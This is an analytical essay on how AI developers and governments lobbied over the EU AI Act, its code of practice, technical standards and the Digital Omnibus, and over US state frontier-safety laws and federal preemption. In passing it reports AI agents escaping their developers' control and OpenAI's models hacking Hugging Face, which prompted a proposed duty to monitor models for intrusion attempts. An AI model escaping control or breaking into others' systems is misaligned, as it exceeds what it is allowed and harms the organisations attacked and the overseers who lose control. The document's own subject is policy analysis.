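OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the seven-page white paper that the company sent three months later. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment. It also asked for exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

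Google and Microsoft held the same position on who should have to comply. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems would find some of the high-risk rules "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In an open letter that autumn, Microsoft argued that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because nobody can meet the requirements for a high-risk tool without knowing its purpose.

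Microsoft had a point, because hiring tools and medical tools fail in different ways and the developer of the underlying model can't test for every use. But a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data either. Schyns reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign a letter in which BSA, a trade group that Microsoft created, opposed the rules. Schyns explains that any obligations the large developers escaped would fall on small firms. This would have moved costs in a similar way to raising rivals' costs, although the small firms were mostly customers rather than rivals.

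ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made these models hard to leave out of the Act. In March 2023 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on it proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI that month. In June Parliament settled on a separate category, "foundation models" (roughly, general-purpose models), with its own duties. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported this category.

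In May 2023, at about the same time, Sam Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then took the threat back. The two positions are compatible, since a company can believe that future models need a licence and that GPT-3 didn't need the high-risk rules. But asking Congress for a licensing law carried little risk, because Congress wasn't close to passing one, while the EU already had a bill under consideration.

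Once Parliament had a text, the companies' requests became more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on papers the group obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company hadn't put on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format the negotiators were using, with the three EU institutions' drafts side by side, but it put its own suggestions in the column for the agreed text.

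In October 2023 the negotiators considered a top tier for the most capable models, which outsiders would vet. In a paper dated four days before the press reported the idea, Microsoft asked for the Act to cover only that tier. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. So the large developers agreed on who should carry the burden of the high-risk rules but disagreed on what should replace them.

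Industry had access to senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that these officials held in 2023 up to the autumn, and industry and trade associations took part in 84 of them. But companies that a law will regulate naturally ask for more meetings than anyone else, and the count doesn't show what the meetings changed.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

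The most effective intervention came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a paper in November 2023 opposing binding rules for foundation models. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that they wanted developers to publish information about their models and sign codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The paper called this arrangement "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

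Two start-ups had been arguing against regulating the models. Mistral AI, in Paris, was only months old and had 22 employees. Its adviser and part-owner Cédric O warned in October that the Act could "kill" the company. In 2022, as President Macron's minister for the digital economy, he had said more regulation was needed. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not the models, and the German government took up the argument.

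Mistral and Aleph Alpha could not match Google's lobbying budget, yet a tiny newcomer apparently helped to sway governments more than the American giants had. Stigler thought it plausible that concentrated industries win by putting more resources into a campaign, but that does not seem to explain this case. The two companies could offer politicians the hope of a European competitor. Governments that compete for an industry have a reason to regulate it lightly, and France had just announced €500 million for AI "champions", while Germany was nearly doubling its AI research budget to almost €1 billion.

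Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture" in Europe was to regulate applications alone, presumably because large American companies could bear compliance costs that Mistral couldn't. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the start-ups themselves captured the process, together with the American companies.

The campaign group also suspects that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two were negotiating while Mistral lobbied. People involved in the Act had noticed the American companies lobbying less near the end. But nobody has shown that Microsoft directed Mistral, which built the kind of model in question and had its own reasons to object.

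### What ended up in the law

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. It granted some of the requests and refused others.

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI and Google, 2022 | Granted, but the models have duties of their own |
| No section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft, 2022 | Refused |
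| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI, 2022 | Largely granted: tools that only do narrow or preparatory tasks can escape the high-risk rules |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Refused in part: developers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of training content |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Granted |
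| Exempt models that aren't on the market | Microsoft, 2023 | Granted in part |
| Labels for AI-made images, audio and video, but not text | Microsoft, 2023 | Refused |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Granted in part: the heaviest duties apply only to them |
| No top tier | Google, October 2023 | Refused |
| Codes of conduct, no penalties at first, no tiers | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes granted; tiers and fines stayed, though fines came a year after the duties |

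The exemption for models that aren't on the market is narrow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models used only for a company's internal processes fall outside the rules, but not if they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. OpenAI's worry about slow safety updates mostly disappeared, because general-purpose models don't need official approval before release.

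How well the companies did depends on which earlier draft the final Act is compared with. Parliament's text of June 2023 was stricter than the Act, and Corporate Europe Observatory complains that most of its binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, had been removed by December. But the developers lost compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which didn't cover general-purpose models. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture therefore has opposite results depending on which draft is the starting point, and either choice is defensible.

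Perrigo's article has a similar problem because it appeared six months before the deal. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for", but she was judging Parliament's version. Her verdict still holds for the final Act on the largest question, who must meet the high-risk rules, because most of those obligations fall on the companies that turn models into hiring or medical products.

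### A code in place of detail

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists three ways for developers of general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance: follow a code of practice, follow an official European standard once one exists, or prove compliance by other adequate means. When the duties began, no such standard existed for these models and the Commission hadn't requested one, so developers could either follow the code or prove compliance by other means.

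The idea of codes of practice for models seems to have come from the French, German and Italian paper. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed it, and it entered the Act during the final, closed negotiations.

The Commission appointed independent experts, not developers, to lead the drafting of the code, and invited anyone with an interest to comment. It received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session in September 2024. The experts published three drafts and took four rounds of comments from companies, academics, campaign groups and officials. Model developers also had their own workshops. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

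Developers had good reasons to take part. If no adequate code had emerged, the Commission could have imposed common rules, which might have been more burdensome. The Commission has also said that it will place more trust in companies that sign the code, and will mainly check whether they keep their commitments. It can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

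Some developers pushed hard against drafts of the AI Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code, in a report covered by Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Kroet also reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

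The text became looser in some places and stricter in others. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of advanced models had to address, but under the final code they are only asked to consider it. The final safety chapter also requires evaluation by independent outsiders in many cases, which is close to what Microsoft had wanted to keep out of the Act. That requirement would be hard to explain if the companies had controlled the drafting.

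### Who signed and who refused

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three. Anthropic said the code advanced principles it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as a commitment to providing models in Europe, and urged the EU to do more for growth. Google signed reluctantly, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He was also worried about departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets.

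xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. It isn't clear that the Act allows a developer of advanced models to choose its chapters, but the Commission accepted the signature and told xAI to prove in some other way that it meets the remaining duties.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

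Companies' existing practices explain who refused to sign better than copyright lawsuits do, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also sued and still signed. The safety chapter asks for a safety framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one to adapt. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs reasonably well, though nobody has produced evidence that these companies wanted the chapter because it would burden Meta.

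Meta refused to sign the code, but a year later its chief executive drafted the White House accord. Both are voluntary and ask for outside evaluation, but the code also gives the AI Office a detailed account of what complying with the Act involves. Meta may be more willing to make promises when a regulator can't use them.

### Standards and the people who write them

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on technical standards instead of a code. These standards affect frontier developers that sell such systems or supply the companies that make them.

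The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Signing the code of practice does not give a company this presumption.

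For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a standard defines how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy and what counts as a pass. A company whose tool passes has met that duty for most practical purposes. So the people who write the standard decide much of what "appropriate" means.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do this work through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members came from companies or consultancies. Several worked for large American technology companies.

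Consultants make any such count uncertain. An anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that consultants don't have to disclose their clients, and that a company might have one employee and six or seven consultants in a group. The same person said that most campaign groups can't spare the weekly hours the work requires. This is one person's account, and strict confidentiality rules make it hard to check.

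The campaign group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it held no such documents. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

The standards bodies defend themselves by pointing to their procedures. National standards organisations send the experts and cast the formal votes, and drafts go out for public comment. The committees work by consensus, so no company can push a text through alone. Organisations for consumers, workers and small firms have a right to take part. Companies also need to be involved, because developers can't use a standard that ignores how they build their products.

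The European Commission made a similar case in its reply to the Ombudsman. It described standard-setting as private, market-driven and based on consensus, and said that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements. But it does supervise the work. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and groups that represent society. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, and Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

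These controls should catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are less likely to catch omissions. An official who reads a finished draft can see whether each legal requirement has a matching clause, but not what a consumer group would have proposed if it could have afforded to attend.

### The Digital Omnibus

The standards were late, which gave companies a strong argument for delaying the law. In July 2025 more than 45 business leaders, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Mistral signed the code of practice around the same time.

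On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend and simplify the Act. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen insisted the EU was not backing down and only wanted standards and guidelines to be ready before the high-risk rules applied.

Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards or other help they needed, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). This would have given companies with people on JTC 21 an incentive to delay its work, because any delay would have given them more time to comply. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work. The final law dropped this trigger and fixed the start at December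 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside other products.

Parliament and the member states also restored some protections that the Commission had wanted to relax (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Companies must still register a system in an EU database even if they think it is exempt from the high-risk rules, and they may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only when strictly necessary. Legislators cut the extra time for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. They also strengthened the AI Office and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

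The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The new ban starts in December 2026, and the labelling deadline is the same month.

The delay may leave some high-risk systems permanently exempt. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the maker changes those systems significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by the end of 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay exempt indefinitely. Companies therefore have a reason to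 release high-risk systems before the rules take effect.

Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, argue that the proposals came from industry lobbyists' wish lists. Digital companies' declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Soares reports that the two groups found that 69% of the Commission meetings they analysed in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations.

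The result doesn't seem to give frontier developers much of what they wanted, though. The business leaders asked for a two-year delay. Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems got sixteen months, while the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them started on schedule. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for doing too little. She thinks that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. If industry had controlled the process, it would presumably have got the lighter duties she wanted as well as the delay.

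### Expertise or capture?

The Act closely fits the theory of incomplete law in one respect. Legislators had to add rules for generative AI midway through negotiating a law designed for something else, and they delegated what they couldn't specify. The code became most detailed where the Act was vaguest. The safety and security section of its third draft was 61 pages long.

But the difficulty of foreseeing the technology was only part of why legislators left the gap. Parliament had written fuller duties for foundation models in June 2023. Three governments then argued for codes instead, after companies had lobbied at least two of them to leave models unregulated. Pistor and Xu treat incompleteness as a condition that lawmakers have to cope with, but in Brussels interested parties could also ask for it.

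The companies' contributions to the code may still have been legitimate. Officials need to know how long a test takes, whether it gives the same result twice and what it would miss, and developers often know this best. Suppose a developer tells the drafters that a biological-weapons test takes three weeks and can't distinguish a novice from an expert. Others can check that claim, and it improves the rule whatever the developer's motive. If the developer adds that the test should therefore be optional, it is stating a preference about how much risk the public should bear, and its technical knowledge gives that preference no extra weight.

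An outsider can separate the two only by seeing who proposed what. The code does fairly well here because the public can compare its drafts, though it can't see everything that developers told the drafters in workshops. JTC 21 does badly, because if the Commission can't say who employs the experts, it can't tell whether a clause reflects wide agreement among engineers or the interests of one company with seven representatives. The standards may turn out to be excellent, but the process gives outsiders little reason to expect that. Publishing experts' affiliations and consultants' clients, as the complaint to the Ombudsman demands, would take little effort and wouldn't deprive the committee of any expertise.

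Public submissions are also an imperfect guide to what companies think. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) examined 348 submissions to the Commission's AI consultations of 2020 and 2021 from respondents who had also answered survey questions, and used a language model to rate how much concern about AI each text expressed. Business associations sounded more concerned about AI's risks in their texts than in their survey answers, the opposite of what one would expect from lobbyists who simply play down danger. Public authorities showed a smaller gap or the reverse.

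The gap is weak evidence of insincerity, however. The ratings measured how prominent a worry was in the text, while the survey measured how strong the worry was, and on safety the two measures were almost unrelated across the sample. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina decline to infer a strategy from the gap. An association might stress risks because it wants to look responsible, or because it is responding to a consultation about AI's risks.

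Now that the Omnibus has given the AI Office more power, a better test of the developers' motives is whether they support a larger staff for it and answer its questions fully. Officials had to learn of some agent escapes from the press, which counts somewhat against OpenAI and Anthropic.

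## State safety laws and the campaign to displace them

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the main American fights over binding rules have taken place in the states. Legislatures in three states have passed bills setting safety duties for frontier models. California's passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then its successor, SB 53. New York's passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois's passed SB 315. The developers' positions changed from one bill to the next, as their letters and statements show.

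| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta and trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Asked for major amendments, then judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Opposed | Google and Meta objected by letter; the California Chamber of Commerce and allied groups opposed it |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the governor to accept EU or federal commitments as compliance; asked for a stricter law in 2026 | Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
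| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Supported the rewritten version | Supported the rewritten version | Tech:NYC, a local industry group, welcomed the rewritten version |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed, after backing another bill with a liability shield | NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it |

xAI doesn't fit the pattern, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly backed SB 1047.

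### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July 2024 version required developers to test a model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred, and a new agency would write guidance on good practice.

Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it couldn't support this version. It argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked, citing its own safety policy, which had turned out to be ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product. It wanted the state to require each developer to publish a safety plan, let the developer decide what the plan contained, and punish lies about it. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also asked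 legislators to drop the new agency and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Legislators accepted many of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between its own version and the original. The bill no longer created the agency, but it still required developers to undergo audits and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". His letter was weaker than an endorsement, though people have often remembered it as one.

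In its own letter on the same day, OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological weapons are a matter of national security and belong with the federal government, that states would compete with Washington for the few available experts, and that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety plans for these risks, but it didn't say which duty was too heavy or propose different wording. Anthropic's seven-page list of amendments was much easier for a legislator to use, whatever Anthropic's motive.

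Opponents also cited the voluntary commitments of 2023. OpenAI's letter mentioned them as federal work already under way, along with President Biden's executive order, which lasted another five months. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators to vote no and presented its members' signatures on the White House commitments as part of the national approach it preferred. Forestalling theory predicts this use of a voluntary promise, and because the argument appears in the lobbying papers, the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's private motives.

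The other large developers warned that the bill would harm California's economy. Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties also fall only on the largest developers.

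| | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Testing | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Describe their testing in a framework they write themselves |
| Liability | A developer could share liability for a catastrophe, depending partly on the quality of its safety plan | No new liability for harm; fines for breaking their own framework |
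| Shutdown | Be able to switch off models under their control | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | None |
| Transparency | Publish a safety plan and be honest about it | Publish a framework and a report on each powerful new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |

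SB 53 became weaker on audits as it moved through the legislature, but its definition of a catastrophe became broader. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft that required audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, in that draft, to more than 50.

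Anthropic (2025) endorsed the weaker bill, SB 53, and praised it for requiring disclosure where SB 1047 had "prescriptive technical mandates". The company said the duties would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, developers would be increasingly tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Schelling's hockey players reasoned the same way about helmets, but a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs could also make this argument.

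SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies write their own plans, the state mainly enforces publication and honesty, and the reporting deadline is 15 days. It lacks the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic then called the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Anthropic also warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 only partly fixes this, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it acknowledged some gaps and asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

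In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter doesn't name SB 53. Its point about expertise is fair, since federal testers can use classified information that California's officials can't see. But a company would have satisfied a binding rule through a voluntary commitment, and an agreement with CAISI doesn't oblige it to publish anything.

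A year later, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control systems company, who thinks the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers but may also be necessary.

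The new monitoring duty wouldn't keep out start-ups while the $500 million threshold remains, and in 2025 OpenAI itself asked California to exempt small developers. The duty could still raise a large competitor's costs, whereas OpenAI had already paid for such monitoring. The request is equally consistent with OpenAI having learned something alarming in July. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments, according to Nair (2026).

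### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of it with SB 53's text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that in negotiations the sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a duty to describe safety measures in detail, and a new state office with broader authority than California's. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on how much a company spent on computing, which would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue and more of the Chinese companies.

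The bill originally also required audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the rewritten law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce differences between states.

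In New York, the industry used California's compromise as an upper limit on regulation. Alex Bores, one of the New York bill's sponsors, said that the final law had at least shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step", and developments in Illinois support that view.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which a developer that published a safety plan would not be liable for a catastrophe unless it caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior explains that courts usually hold companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Anthropic called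 SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill that required plans for public safety and for protecting children, and made developers liable for some harms to children.

OpenAI's account of its position changed. In April a spokesperson said the company supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced serious risks while letting people use the technology. By late May, Chris Lehane was saying that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The shield was the bill's most important part, so it would have been hard to overlook. OpenAI's later endorsement of SB 315 may have been a change of mind, a response to the criticism, or both.

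SB 315 is the strictest of the state laws because it makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year. It also requires them to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and Amazon among its partners, objected that the audits would make companies expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. A representative of TechNet, another trade group, told a committee that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois.

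The objection has some merit, because few organisations have ever audited a frontier developer. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors. It also points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a company against vague promises.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though it goes further than SB 53. The pattern of companies supporting weaker bills held from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, but not for SB 315. Part of the explanation may be that a third similar law adds little work for a company already complying with two. Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy work now centred on getting a series of similar state laws passed, a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic's shift is larger than it looks, because SB 315 includes compulsory audits, which the company had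 worried about in 2024, and a 72-hour deadline, which it had objected to that year.

### Three attempts to override the states

While these laws were passing, the industry was seeking federal preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws. Meta, OpenAI and Google favoured it in 2025. Anthropic opposed it, although it agreed that a federal safety law would be better than separate state ones. In its 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had explained that it wouldn't wait for Congress, which in theory should act but probably wouldn't do so in time.

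In 2025 Congress considered preempting state AI laws without replacing them with safety rules of its own. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, then forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. A second attempt at preemption failed later in the year. These defeats are hard to explain with a simple theory of regulatory capture, because most of the leading developers wanted a moratorium, the president supported it, and his party controlled both houses.

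After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. The order set up the task force to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money from a $42.5 billion programme to extend broadband. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Illinois still passed SB 315 the following spring.

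The third attempt offered federal rules in exchange for limiting state ones. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had federal duties that were in some ways heavier than any state's.

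According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required licensed auditors to check a developer's compliance with its safety plan every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. It would also have made CAISI a permanent office with $300 million over three years. Developers could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so by the fourth day the penalty for a single violation could have exceeded the maximum fine for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois.

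Critics objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor of state law into a "federal ceiling". Carson also leads Public First, an election fund whose largest known donor is Anthropic. Trahan's office replied that the draft would write the state safety laws into federal law and that state attorneys general would still enforce them.

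Both sides had a point. The draft would have covered developers nationwide and set more severe penalties. But it would have left states unable to respond if a new danger appeared during the three years, and states had so far acted much faster than Congress. The duties and most of the freeze would also have expired together unless Congress renewed them, leaving companies and states to argue about the rules again around 2029.

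The draft could have gone through as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors divided it. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. In September, 107 Democrats unsuccessfully asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

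In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses. Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

That change removes most of what the industry wanted from preemption, because under a federal minimum companies would still face stricter rules in Illinois and in any state that later went further. The bill would also need Trump's signature and 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. The new version should still appeal to developers that wanted federal safety rules for their own sake, but those that mainly wanted to avoid state laws have little reason to support it.

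### The patchwork and China

One of the two main arguments for preemption is that companies can't cope with a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) wrote that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year, and that passing even some of them could slow innovation without improving safety.

However, most bills never become law, and the three frontier safety laws are very similar. New York rewrote its bill around California's text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two. A developer can comply with all three by writing one framework (as OpenAI has done), paying for one audit a year and meeting the shortest reporting deadline.

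The argument is better for other kinds of AI law. Rules on training data, watermarks or automated hiring decisions differ more from state to state, and many apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue and no lawyer for each state. Small companies have reason to complain about those differences, but that doesn't justify overriding the frontier safety laws, which exempt small companies from most of their duties.

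State experiments can also help bring about federal law, a benefit the patchwork argument leaves out. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of SB 315, told WIRED that state laws make federal action more likely. The June draft gives his claim some support, at least in its wording, because it adopts the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk that the states had already written.

The other argument is that regulation would help China. Lehane wrote to Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their competitors had to. He compared state rules to red tape for California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. Trump cited competition with China as a reason for his executive order.

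Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this argument holds only if deregulating gives a country a lasting lead, regulation slows developers considerably, and winning the race without safeguards makes the country safer. He disputes all three claims. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he relies largely on studies of environmental rules, which often found small effects on competitiveness and sometimes found that regulation encouraged innovation. On the third, he argues that unregulated models would also help attackers, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build.

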